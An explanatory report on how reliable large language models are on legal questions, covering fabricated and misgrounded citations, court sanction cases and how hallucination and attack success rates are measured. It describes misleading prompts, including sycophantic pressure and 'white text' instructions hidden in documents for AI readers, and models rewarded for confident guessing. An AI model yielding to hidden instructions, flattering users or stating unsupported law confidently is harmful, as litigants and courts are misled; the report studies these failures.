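# How reliable are large language models on legal questions when the prompt is misleading?

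## What must a reliable answer to a legal question get right?

A large language model is a computer program that answers a question by predicting a likely next word, or part of a word, adding it to the text, and repeating until the answer is complete. It learns to do this in training by processing an enormous quantity of writing and adjusting its internal settings to improve its predictions. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Developers also train the models to follow instructions and work through problems in steps, but predicting words does not by itself involve looking up the law. The UK Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) describes a chatbot's output as the combination of words that the model predicts to be most likely, which is "not necessarily the most accurate answer".

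A model's recalled knowledge is what it can state from training alone. It ends at the date training stopped and favours the material most common on the internet. The UK Judiciary warns that what chatbots say about the law is often based heavily on American and historic material, which is of limited use to an English judge.

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search program picks passages for each question out of a collection, such as a civil code or a database of judgments, and adds them to the prompt. The model then writes its answer from those passages. The collection can be current even if the model's training is not, and the reader can compare the answer with the passages. But the search may fetch the wrong article, and the model may misread the right one or add something from its training. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026)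 points out that an error can start in the search, in the writing or in the interaction of the two, which makes these systems harder to diagnose than a model on its own.

### Five tests of a supported answer

Two people can ask the same legal question and need different answers because one of them lives in another state, asks a year later, or rents from a public body. A legal conclusion must also rest on an authority, meaning a statute, regulation or judgment that has legal force in the case at hand. A reliable answer therefore has to pass five tests: the authority exists, it supports what the answer attributes to it, it applies in the right jurisdiction, it is still in force, and it fits the facts.

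*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026) defines a "warranted" legal claim using almost the same list. It describes warrant as a relation among the claim, the authority and the legal context, which includes the jurisdiction, the date and the stage of the case. Whether a source applies depends partly on whether it fits the facts. The paper also adds a condition about the source's legal status, since a dissenting opinion or an agency's FAQ page may contain the exact sentence in question and still not be controlling law. In the five-test version, this condition belongs under support, because a source has to support the claim as strongly as the answer states it.

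They also invented a question to show how an answer can be right in nearly every respect. Someone who has lost a federal civil case against the US Department of Veterans Affairs asks whether the deadline to appeal is 30 days. Suppose a chatbot says yes and cites Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 4(a)(1)(A).

| Test | The 30-day answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The authority exists | Rule 4(a)(1)(A) is a real provision | Pass |
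| It supports what the answer attributes to it | It sets a 30-day period for ordinary civil appeals | Pass |
| It applies in the jurisdiction | The case is in federal court and the rule governs federal appeals | Pass |
| It is still in force | The 30-day period is current | Pass |
| It fits the facts | The opponent is a federal agency, and Rule 4(a)(1)(B) gives 60 days in such cases | Fail |

A person who reads that answer on day 40 will conclude that it is too late to appeal, when 20 days remain. The same answer would have been correct if the opponent had been a private company. The opposite mistake is worse, because someone who lost to a private company and is told "60 days" may file too late. Taranukhin and Shwartz mark the answer down for support as well as for fit, because the rule supports "ordinary civil appeals are due in 30 days" but not "your appeal is due in 30 days". Whether this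 counts as one failure or two depends on how broadly one reads the claim, but the advice is wrong either way.

A direct answer is not always the right response. If the user had not named the opponent, a reliable system would have asked, or given both periods and explained what determines which one applies. Taranukhin and Shwartz therefore grade what a system does as well as what it asserts: whether it answers, narrows the claim, asks for a missing fact, warns, corrects a mistaken assumption or abstains (declines to answer, or explains that the sources do not settle the question). A system that refuses every question also scores badly, because it withholds procedural information that the law supports. The researchers' trial of the scheme used six prompts and 18 answers that they wrote themselves. It shows that a grader can judge whether a citation is real and relevant separately from whether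 the conclusion is supported, but it does not measure how often actual models confuse the two.

### False, unsupported and misgrounded claims

Researchers use the word "hallucination" for several different faults in a model's answers. A claim is false if it misstates the law. It is contradicted if a source that the answer cites, or that someone supplied, shows it to be false. It is unsupported if that source neither states nor implies it, though the claim may well be true. Misgrounding means citing a real authority for a proposition it does not support.

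Two of these faults appear in an English housing case, *Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025). A homeless man was challenging a London council's failure to house him while it reviewed its decision on his case. His barrister wrote in the grounds that section 188(3) of the Housing Act 1996 "requires" a council to provide accommodation during such a review. The High Court noted that under the section the authority "may" do so. The statute is real and relevant, but the claim about it is misgrounded and false. The barrister also cited a judgment, *El Gendi v Camden*, that does not exist. Its reference number belongs to a case about a charity's business rates. The court was considering actual or suspected use of AI by lawyers, though people make both kinds of mistake without it. A reader who checked only whether each authority existed would have caught the fake judgment but missed the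 error about section 188(3).

In the appeal example, a RAG system might fetch only the 30-day and 60-day provisions, then add that a court can extend the deadline for excusable neglect. That claim is true, because another part of Rule 4 allows it, but the supplied text doesn't support it. Studies that report "hallucinations" can differ in how they treat such claims. Das and colleagues count it as a hallucination in their main measure but not in a stricter one, which covers only contradicted claims. The early Stanford study summarised in Stanford HAI's *Hallucinating Law* (2024) was concerned with departures from actual legal facts.

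When a model answers from recalled knowledge, the answer can only be checked against the law itself. When someone supplies documents, the answer can also be checked against those, and the two checks can give different results. If the document is a repealed version of a statute, an answer that follows it will be false as a statement of current law, while an answer that ignores it and recalls the present rule will be true but unsupported by the document. A historian summarising the old statute needs the faithful answer, but a tenant deciding what to do tomorrow needs the true one, preferably with a warning that the document is out of date.

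### Prompts that mislead

In this field, an adversarial prompt is an input designed to get a wrong or unsupported answer from a model, whether or not its author means harm. The author is usually a researcher looking for weaknesses. Four kinds of adversarial prompt matter for legal questions.

A false-premise question takes an incorrect statement of law for granted. Stanford HAI gives the example of asking why Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented in *Obergefell*, the US Supreme Court's same-sex marriage case, when she was in the majority. Das and colleagues give the example of asking how the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European data protection law, requires companies to submit their assessments and safeguards to a public registry. The GDPR contains no such requirement. A good answer has to reject the false assumption first, and an answer that only explains "how" is wrong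 because it accepts that assumption.

A prompt can also mislead through pressure from the user. The user may object to a correct answer, for instance by saying that a lawyer friend disagrees, or may ask from the start for support for only one side. These prompts test for sycophancy, a model's tendency to go along with what the user says or wants instead of what the evidence supports. One-sided requests are hard to grade because arguing one side is a large part of what lawyers do. Taranukhin and Shwartz sensibly hold that a losing argument can be warranted if it states the current law accurately, presents any proposed change to the law as an argument, and discloses contrary authority.

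Researchers also alter the legal material they give the model. They change "may" to "must" in a statute, change a date, or remove the one fact that decides the result, then check whether the answer changes as it should. Users can create the same problem by pasting in an old version of a contract or regulation. Misleading material can also be deliberate. The UK Judiciary warns judges about "white text", instructions that a party hides in a document in white on a white background, where a computer can read them but a person cannot.

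Rewording a question means asking it in other words, in another order or with spelling mistakes. This does not change the law or the facts, so the conclusion should not change either.

This section is about wrong answers. Jailbreaking, which means getting a model to produce content its developer has forbidden, is a separate problem, because a model could refuse every forbidden request and still give a tenant the wrong deadline.

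Most of these prompts also occur when nobody is trying to mislead the model. In *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, Lou and Shin (2026) argue that standard legal test sets make models look better than they are, because legal experts have already organised the facts, removed the irrelevant ones and made the stage of the case clear. People without a lawyer do none of this. They bring popular misconceptions about the law, which act as false premises, and they bury the important fact in the middle of a long story or leave it out. Lou and Shin cite a survey of US federal chief judges and court clerks in which buried and omitted facts were among the recurring problems in these people's filings. *PLawBench* (2026), a test of models on realistic legal work, adds that clients sometimes conceal unfavourable details and use legal terms to describe how they feel. For example, someone may claim to have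 been "defrauded" when the legal elements of fraud are missing.

A small experiment suggests how much people leave out of their legal questions. *LexPilot* (2026), a test of how models handle consultations on Chinese civil cases, had 16 undergraduates spend two minutes on the claims and facts of each real case, then write to a legal assistant from memory as if they were the plaintiff. The eight law students included 86.6% of the details that experts had marked as key to the dispute. The other eight included 68.1%, in messages almost as long. These students are a rough stand-in for people in real disputes, who know far more about their cases but also have reasons to slant them. Still, the gap is unsurprising, because legal training partly teaches people what to mention. The veteran who writes only "I lost my federal case" has unintentionally left out what a model needs to avoid the 30-day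 mistake.

### Who asks, and what an error costs

Das and colleagues used questions from the perspectives of three people who stand to lose different things: a legal expert interpreting a provision, an officer concerned with compliance and institutional duties, and a citizen who wants to know about rights and obligations.

Lawyers have a professional duty to check, and courts punish those who don't. In England, the High Court of Justice listed its options as public admonition, costs orders, striking out the case, referral to a regulator, contempt proceedings and, in the worst cases, referral to the police. In the United States, a federal court ordered an Oregon lawyer to pay $109,700 in sanctions and costs, possibly a record at the time, according to OPB's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026). Damien Charlotin, of the business school HEC Paris, keeps a worldwide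 database of decisions about AI-invented material in court. It held 2,334 cases in November, when *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) profiled him. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) notes that most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

New cases in Charlotin's database fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 376 in the third. He largely credits better models and tools, and does not regard hallucinations as a major problem. He may be right about invented authorities, but his database includes a case only after a court has noticed a fault, and invented authorities are the easiest fault to notice. Hicks describes AI-written briefs that concede points the client did not need to give up, or rely on real decisions that another court has since set aside. These briefs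 can pass for ordinary legal writing. A fall in fake citations is therefore good evidence about whether cited authorities exist, but weak evidence about the other four tests.

Compliance staff turn legal answers into procedures, so people across an organisation can repeat a single mistake. A company that wrongly believed the GDPR had set up a registry would spend money publishing documents it could have kept private. Overlooking a real duty is more dangerous, because the regulation allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for the most serious infringements.

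People without a lawyer are the largest group, at least in American courts. About three-quarters of the roughly 20 million civil cases filed in state courts each year involve at least one person without a lawyer, according to figures collected by Lou and Shin. In federal courts, their share of new non-prisoner civil cases held at around 11% for years and reached 16.8% in fiscal 2025, according to *Pro Se Automation*, a study of some 4.6 million cases. Many now draft with AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*, from November 2026, reports signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the 2026 complaints examined in Santa Clara County, compared with almost none in 2022. The exact share is uncertain, because one detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same complaints depending on its settings, and the researchers had to calibrate their estimate against filings with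 known AI errors. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* gives a similar figure for San Francisco, excluding debt-collection cases.

These users can lose things that are often impossible to get back. In *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice*, Escher, Elliott and colleagues (2026) built test conversations from 65 court decisions about people who had relied on unlicensed advisers in areas such as immigration, foreclosure and family law, and ran them through 23 chatbot models. They classified 58.4% of the responses as the kind of individual advice that courts reserve for lawyers. This figure does not measure the quality of the advice, which four attorneys assessed by reading ten conversations each. Their main complaint, ahead of invented cases, was that the chatbots did not ask for essential facts. They also saw advice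 that could lead to deportation, the loss of a home or the separation of a family if someone acted on it, though the study did not follow real users to see whether anyone had.

Chatbot users generally can't sue for malpractice as a lawyer's client can, and they are unlikely to spot a mistake in time. The UK Judiciary observes that a chatbot may be the only source of advice for some litigants, who rarely have the skills to verify what it tells them. According to Lou and Shin, the harm compounds because the people whose prompts are most likely to produce an error are also the least able to detect one, especially when the answer agrees with what they already believed about the law.

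## Why can a well-written answer hide an unsupported legal conclusion?

American lawyers cite cases in a fixed format. "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348, 352–53 (2d Cir. 1993)" means a 1993 case from the federal appeals court in New York. It should begin on page 348 of volume 995 of the *Federal Reporter*, second series, with the relevant passage on pages 352 and 353. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, use this citation as an example of a hallucination. They had eight successive ChatGPT models draft legal documents, then looked up the more than 8,000 case citations that resulted. The format of this one is perfect, but page 348 of that volume belongs to *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*

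### Legal form is easier to learn than legal content

A model can learn a citation's format from other citations, because they all follow the same pattern, but no pattern connects a case's name to its page number. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) analyzes this difference mathematically. It contrasts spelling, which follows patterns and which models rarely get wrong, with strangers' birthdays, which follow no pattern.

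Their argument compares writing with a simpler task. Take a pile of plausible statements, half of them true and half false, and ask which are true. A language model can take this test because it gives every possible text a probability, and the tester can count a statement as "true" when its probability exceeds a threshold. Kalai and colleagues proved that, for a model that has only learned from raw text,

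errors in what it writes ≥ 2 × (errors on the true-or-false test) − (true statements ÷ plausible false ones) − δ

The first two quantities are rates, and δ measures how far off the model's probabilities are, which is usually a small amount at this stage. Suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday and spreads its guesses evenly over 365 dates. The true date doesn't stand out, so the model rejects every date and gets half the test wrong. Twice one half is 1, and subtracting the ratio of true to false dates, 1/364, leaves about 99.7%. The model must therefore be wrong at least that often when it names a date. This result holds even if the training text has no mistakes, though mistakes would increase the errors. For the same reason, if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, a model at this stage should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

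Similarly, a landmark Supreme Court judgment appears in thousands of documents, while an obscure trial court ruling may appear in only one. Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Legal Fictions*, found that models answered more accurately about prominent courts and well-known cases. When asked to name the court or the judge, models tended to give famous ones, so their wrong answers were often names that a reader would recognise.

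A holding, meaning what the court decided, is easier to predict than a page number because similar cases often have similar outcomes. A model can therefore produce a sensible holding for a judgment it has no information about. This improves accuracy, but it also makes wrong holdings harder to spot, because they describe what the law might well have been.

A model that is given the judgment doesn't have to remember it, but still has to read it correctly. Judgments set out the losing side's arguments and the decision under appeal in much the same language as the court's own conclusion. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested three commercial research tools that retrieve legal documents before answering. One, from the legal database Westlaw, reported that a court had recognised players' full intellectual property rights in the online game *Second Life*, but the passage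 it cited described an announcement by the defendant, the company behind the game.

The researchers traced 61% of the Westlaw tool's hallucinated answers at least partly to reasoning errors like this one, and 20% to poor retrieval. For Lexis+ AI, LexisNexis's rival product, the figures were 28% for reasoning errors and 47% for poor retrieval. These are informed guesses, since the companies don't reveal exactly which text reaches the model, but they suggest that a better search engine would fix only some of the errors.

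### Tests and raters can reward a guess

A model that always replied "I don't know" would make none of these errors. Developers could therefore train models to abstain when unsure, and the later stages of training do partly aim to reduce hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage abstaining. Most benchmarks for comparing models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A model with a 30% chance of being right gains 0.3 points on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining. If the benchmark deducted one point for a wrong answer, the same guess would lose 0.4 points on average, and abstaining would score better. Kalai and colleagues want developers to change the scoring of the main benchmarks, because a few extra hallucination tests won't outweigh all the tests that reward guessing.

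In May 2025, DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, was asked three times for Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

Human preferences can have the same effect. Developers often train models on people's ratings of answers, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one, so a plausible invention can score higher than an admission of ignorance. Users may also ask for confidence. When Magesh and colleagues tested GPT-4, they told it to cite cases and not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary" so that its answers would be comparable to those of the commercial tools. A busy lawyer might easily give it the same instructions.

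All this explains why a model might guess, but not how many legal errors are guesses and how many come from misreading a source. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarises a proof by Xu and colleagues of a stronger claim, that every language model will hallucinate on some inputs. Those inputs may be strange ones, so the proof is little help in estimating how often a model will be wrong about a tenant's deadline.

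### Missing support leaves no mark in the text

People who half-remember a case tend to write something vague, such as "there was a case in the nineties," and leave out the page number. A model produces supported and unsupported sentences by the same process, and its guesses are often specific. Kalai and colleagues give the example of answering "September 30" when "sometime in autumn" would have been honest.

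An answer can link to a real source that doesn't support it. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, and the links generally led to real documents. But when Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it offered *Luther v. Locke*, a real case by a different judge. As the researchers point out, a tool that linked to *Brown v. Board of Education* in every answer would also be "hallucination-free" in this sense.

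The signals around a citation can mislead too. When asked about abortion law, Lexis+ AI gave the "undue burden" test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. It cited a later case that described *Casey*, and that case carried a favourable symbol in the list of citations because no court had overturned it.

Westlaw's tool, by contrast, repeated rules from overruled cases without a citation. Magesh and colleagues suspect that it wrote the sentence, then added citations and left out any case that Westlaw had flagged as bad law. If so, a feature meant to keep bad cases out of the answer also removed the reader's best clue that the sentence was wrong.

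### Confidence is a poor guide

If a model were confident only when it was right, readers could learn when to trust it. Dahl and colleagues tested how closely confidence matched accuracy on questions about federal cases, using four models from 2023 or earlier. They extracted a confidence score for each answer, sorted the answers into ten groups by confidence, and compared each group's average confidence with its share of right answers. The average gap is called the expected calibration error. An error of 0 means that confidence matched accuracy in every group, and 0.19 means that they differed by 19 percentage points on average.

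| Model | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|
| PaLM 2 (Google) | 0.057 |
| GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) | 0.099 |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 0.190 |
| Llama 2 (Meta) | 0.421 |

All four models were overconfident. GPT-4 hallucinated least, but its confidence predicted whether an answer was correct less well than PaLM 2's or GPT-3.5's did, so its errors, though rarer, were more likely to mislead.

Developers have since replaced these models, so the numbers are out of date. The gap between accuracy and calibration still matters, because a more accurate model is not automatically better at signalling doubt. More encouragingly, *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites work showing that larger models can judge their own answers reasonably well on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. But legal questions seldom come with a list of options, and Dahl and colleagues found the worst calibration on complex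 questions and questions about lower courts, where a reader most needs a warning. In any case, an ordinary user sees only the prose and not a confidence score.

### One bankruptcy answer, checked

In May 2024, Westlaw's tool generated a statement for Magesh and colleagues that a paragraph in Rule 4007 of the Federal Rules of Bankruptcy Procedure makes certain filing deadlines "jurisdictional".

Bankruptcy can release people from their debts, and lawyers call this release a discharge. A creditor who thinks a debt should not be discharged, for example because the debtor obtained the money by fraud, can file a complaint. Under the current text of *Rule 4007. Determining Whether a Debt Is Dischargeable*, the creditor generally has 60 days from the first date set for the creditors' meeting to do so. If that deadline is jurisdictional, the court has no power to hear a late complaint, and the debtor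 can object to the lateness at any time, even after losing. If it isn't, a debtor who waits too long to object loses the right to object.

| What the reader sees | What checking finds |
|---|---|
| A numbered rule on the right subject | Rule 4007 exists and does set deadlines for these complaints |
| A paragraph that calls the deadlines jurisdictional | The rules contain no such paragraph |
| A precise legal conclusion | The Supreme Court rejected it in 2004 for a nearly identical deadline |
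| A statement of current law | The claim seems to come from a 1996 bankruptcy decision that the tool had retrieved |

The 2004 case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Kontrick v. Ryan*. Andrew Kontrick, a doctor, had filed for bankruptcy, and his former associate Robert Ryan opposed the discharge. After the deadline, Ryan added a claim that Kontrick had fraudulently moved money to his wife. Kontrick answered the claim without objecting that it was late. Only after losing did he argue that the deadline was jurisdictional, meaning the court had never had power over the claim. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Only Congress can set the jurisdiction of the lower federal courts, and Congress had put no time limit in the statute. The deadline came from the bankruptcy rules, and under Rule 9030 those rules do not extend or limit jurisdiction. Because the deadline was not jurisdictional, Kontrick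 had objected too late.

That decision concerned Rule 4004, which covers objections to the discharge as a whole. The Court noted that Rule 4007(c) sets "essentially the same" time limits but did not rule on that provision. Magesh and colleagues therefore write only that Rule 4007's deadlines are "unlikely" to be jurisdictional. It is certain that the missing paragraph is fabricated, but only very probable that the legal conclusion is wrong.

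In 1996 the conclusion would have been defensible. Courts disagreed on the point, and a federal appeals court had described the Rule 4004 deadline as jurisdictional two years earlier. A reader who checked the answer against the retrieved decision might therefore have found that the decision seemed to support it. To catch the mistake, the reader had to read the rule itself or look for later decisions. A debtor who trusted the answer could repeat Kontrick's error of assuming there was no hurry to object.

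### Five kinds of citation error

Liu and colleagues sorted the citation errors they found in court filings into five types. The examples below come from American filings, except for the wrong page number, which the researchers planted in a real brief to test checking software.

| Error | Example | What it takes to notice |
|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | A plaintiff without a lawyer cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)" | A search for the case, though free databases also lack some real ones |
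| The name and number belong to different cases | A lawyer cited *Tinch v. Video Indus. Servs.* with a database number that belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob* | A search for the number as well as the name |
| The page is wrong | The brief pointed to page 511 instead of page 514 | A copy with the official page numbers, which free databases generally lack |
| The quotation is wrong | A plaintiff attributed to *Chambers v. NASCO* a sentence that is not in the decision | A search of the full text for the exact words |
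| The case does not support the claim | A lawyer cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* for a rule about proving defamatory words that the judgment does not discuss | Reading and understanding the judgment |

Wrong page numbers are hard to catch because checkers lack access to the sources, not because the errors are subtle. An automated checker built on GPT-5 found only 18.2% of them. They also do the least harm, since the case may still support the point. Nor do they prove that anyone used AI, since the same checker found more than ten ordinary citation typos in briefs from before 2022.

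Misgrounding, the last type in the table, matters most because it changes the legal conclusion, and it can be very slight. In one planted example, the original brief stated that "these rules" could not support a claim for retaliatory discharge, meaning dismissal as punishment. The altered version extended this to any private policy under Kansas law. The case was real and on the right subject, so a reader could catch the error only by noticing that the claim had become too broad.

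The five types mostly concern whether an authority exists and whether it supports the claim. A brief can cite real cases that support its claims and still rely on one that a later court overruled, or one from the wrong jurisdiction. Charlotin's database has a separate label for overturned cases. For one Oregon decision from December 2025, he recorded two of them, along with an invented case and a false quotation.

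### What readers let through

Court filings show that fluent legal text can get past trained readers. The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a New York lawyer filed a brief containing cases that ChatGPT had invented. In June 2023 the court sanctioned the lawyer and called such conduct an abuse of the adversary system. eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025) points to a similar ruling eight days earlier, in *Scott v. Federal National Mortgage Association*, where a plaintiff without a lawyer had filed several fake citations and quotations.

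By May 2026, Liu and colleagues had counted more than 1,000 filings with fabricated citations by combining their own research with public datasets, including Charlotin's. Charlotin's database alone grew from 149 cases in June 2025 (eDiscovery Today's count) to 1,545 a year later (TinyApps, *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026). In the United Kingdom, the barrister Matthew Lee reported in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) that his tracker had reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October.

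None of these counts gives an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings people wrote with AI. The total number of lawsuits is no substitute, because many involve no AI. The counts are also incomplete, because Charlotin's database mostly leaves out errors that no court noticed. A rising count could mean more errors, more people using AI, or judges who have learned what to look for. The filings do show that people submit these errors to courts, where the penalties for being caught are serious.

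Part of the reason is lack of time, which Liu and colleagues found was a common excuse among lawyers for not checking citations. Checking is also becoming more work, because newer ChatGPT models put more citations in each document. The GPT-3.5 models mostly cited landmark cases that a lawyer might know by heart, while later models drew on more obscure ones, which may make for a better argument but have to be looked up. Long answers add to the work because every extra sentence is another claim to check. The Westlaw tool's answers averaged 350 words, against 219 for Lexis+ AI.

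People without legal training have even less knowledge to check an answer against. Schneiders and colleagues (2024), in *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers*, showed lay people legal advice from a language model and from lawyers. In two experiments, participants who didn't know the source were more willing to act on the model's advice, so something in the advice itself must have persuaded them, rather than deference to a computer or distrust of lawyers. In another experiment, participants asked to identify the source did better than chance but far from perfectly.

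Preferring the model's advice is not necessarily a mistake, since it may have been clearer or more useful. The researchers didn't control for length or complexity, so they can't tell which feature of the writing made the difference. They suggest that vocabulary and sentence structure may make a model sound more certain than it should, which would expose clients to invented facts stated confidently. If so, asking a model to write more plainly could make its advice easier to follow without helping readers tell whether the law supports it.

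## How are hallucinations and successful attacks counted?

Published studies use "hallucination rate" for both the share of claims that are hallucinated and the share of answers that contain at least one hallucinated claim. If a chatbot answers a question about the GDPR in 18 statements and the regulation supports 17 of them, the first rate is about 6% (1 of 18) and the second is 100% (1 of 1).

### Claims and answers

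A program splits each answer into claims, the smallest statements that can be checked separately, and compares each claim with a trusted text. The claim-level rate is the share of all claims that are hallucinated, and the answer-level rate is the share of answers that contain at least one hallucinated claim. *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) counts a claim as hallucinated if neither an expert-approved reference answer nor any retrieved passage supports it. A claim copied faithfully from the wrong article therefore does not count as hallucinated, though it may mislead the reader just as badly.

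A low claim-level rate can go with a high answer-level rate because a long answer has many chances to go wrong. If each claim has probability c of being hallucinated, and the errors are independent, an answer with M claims is free of them with probability (1 − c)^M. Therefore

answer-level rate = 1 − (1 − c)^M

In their follow-up study, Das and colleagues report a claim-level rate of 1.5% for a system that combined GPT-5 with keyword search and averaged 17.9 claims per answer about the GDPR. With these figures, the formula gives an answer-level rate of about 24%, but the actual rate was 20.1% (30 of 149 answers).

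The actual rate is lower mainly because errors cluster. Half of the 30 faulty answers had more than one hallucinated claim, and together the 30 had 51. The gap between 24% and 20.1% understates this clustering. The 1.5% behind the 24% prediction appears to be an average of each answer's own rate, which gives a three-claim answer as much weight as a thirty-claim one. Dividing the 51 hallucinated claims by the total of roughly 2,670 claims gives 1.9%, and the formula then predicts 29%.

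A lawyer who plans to check every statement can use the claim-level rate to estimate how many will be wrong. A tenant who will act on the answer as a whole needs the answer-level rate.

Both rates have strict versions that count only contradicted claims, so a strict rate should never exceed the ordinary one. Yet for the same GPT-5 system on Luxembourg's civil code, Das and colleagues report an ordinary answer-level rate of 8.3% and a strict one of 16.6%. Perhaps some claims agreed with a retrieved passage but contradicted the reference answer, which would put them in the strict count only.

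The checking program also makes mistakes. In the benchmark paper, a legal expert found 7 contradicted claims in the GDPR sample. The GPT-4-based program flagged about 38, only one of which was among the expert's seven. On the civil code, it found 8 of the expert's 24 contradicted claims and raised 25 false alarms. The samples are small, but they suggest that the strict rates are the less trustworthy ones here.

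None of these rates counts omissions. A system can improve its answer-level rate by writing less, even if it leaves out an exception that the reader needed. Some studies therefore grade answers against a checklist. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, 2026) uses up to five criteria for each of 110 questions about the EU AI Act. Its "loose" correctness is the share of all criteria met, and its "strict" correctness is the share of questions whose answers meet every criterion. "Strict" here does not refer to contradicted claims.

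The two kinds of score can differ widely. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) grades answers to US legal research questions against an average of 9.4 criteria per question. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, earned 85.4% of the available points but gave a fully correct answer to only 42.9% of the questions. To pass, an answer had to meet every criterion and cite valid sources. On one sample question, Opus 4.8 cited eight real authorities but failed because it missed one of the 12 criteria. Kimi K2.6 met all 12 but failed because it cited nothing. This standard is harsh, but a single missed exception was also the only error in the 30-day appeal answer.

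### Three measures of attack success

Studies of adversarial prompts usually report an attack success rate, but they don't all divide by the same number. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 legal questions correctly. Researchers then add a misleading statement to every question and ask again. This time the model gets 24 of those 80 questions wrong and 4 of the other 20 right.

| | Right under attack | Wrong under attack | Total |
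|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 56 | 24 | 80 |
| Wrong before | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

These results give three different figures.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate under attack | 40 wrong answers ÷ 100 questions | 40% |
| Share of right answers spoiled | 24 spoiled ÷ 80 right before | 30% |
| Relative drop in accuracy | 1 − (60% ÷ 80%) | 25% |

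The failure rate under attack measures how often people who send such prompts will get a bad answer. It does not measure how many of those bad answers the attack caused, since the model had already failed on 16 of the 40 questions before the attack. *AdversaRiskQA* (Szelestey, Snelders and colleagues, 2026) uses prompts that contain false statements and reports the opposite rate, the share of responses that correct the falsehood.

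The share of right answers that the attack spoils measures its damage more closely. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio, 2026) uses this measure for reworded questions, and also requires the new wording to mean the same as the old. The measure ignores the four repairs, which are a useful warning that some of the 24 might have changed without any attack, because models often give different answers to the same prompt. Researchers can check for this by asking the unaltered questions twice. Sharma and colleagues reduced the problem by making each model always choose its most likely next word.

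The relative drop is a net measure, so answers that become correct offset answers that become wrong. It is calculated as a share of the starting accuracy, which suits comparisons between models that start from different levels. A fall from 80% to 60% and a fall from 40% to 30% are both drops of 25%. The drop is negative when accuracy rises. In *J&H*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) added legal provisions to questions about Chinese criminal cases. When they added the correct provision, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 67.1% to 79.8%, a relative drop of −18.9%.

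A 40% failure rate under attack is hard to interpret without an unattacked control. The attack may have caused all the failures, or the model may fail on 40% of such questions anyway. The control also has to differ from the attack in only one respect. In Virgolin and colleagues' "hard mode", a nine-turn conversation comes before the question, and a simulated user then objects that the answer may contain hallucinations. Only the final answer counts. If a system does worse in hard mode than in the single-question "easy mode", either the objection or the long conversation may be responsible.

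The reported success rate also depends on the number of tries. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a study that reported success rates of 89% and 31% for two jailbreaking methods. The 89% was based on the most promising of 392 responses to each prompt, and the 31% on a single response. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance (1 − 0.99^392) of working at least once in 392 independent tries. Similarly, if a legal test words each question in ten ways and counts any wrong answer as a successful attack, a 5% chance of a wrong answer per wording becomes a 40% chance of a success per question, assuming the tries are independent.

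### Language models as graders

Having lawyers check which answers are right is slow and expensive, so many studies use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's answers.

The errors a judge can catch depend on the information it receives. Virgolin and colleagues used GPT-5.4 as the judge and gave it the question, the answer and a checklist of what a good answer should contain. It wrote a short comment and a pass or fail for each criterion, and they ran it three times to see whether the verdicts changed. This judge can miss an invented extra duty if no criterion covers it. Szelestey and colleagues gave their judge the true fact, the false statement, the question and the response, and asked whether a reader would realise that the statement was false. A response can pass that test and still get the rest of the law wrong.

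To check a judge, researchers have people grade some of the same answers. The simplest result is the percentage of verdicts that match, but this can be high by luck if most answers get the same grade. Many studies therefore add Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Drozdov and colleagues had three attorneys and GPT-5.4 grade 341 checklist items. GPT-5.4 agreed with the attorneys' majority verdict on 87.4% of them, and pairs of attorneys agreed with each other on 83.4%. GPT-5.4 passed 66.3% of the items and the majority passed 67.7%, so random grading at those rates would agree about 56% of the time. Kappa adjusts for chance agreement. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.715 between GPT-5.4 and the majority, and 0.644 between pairs of attorneys.

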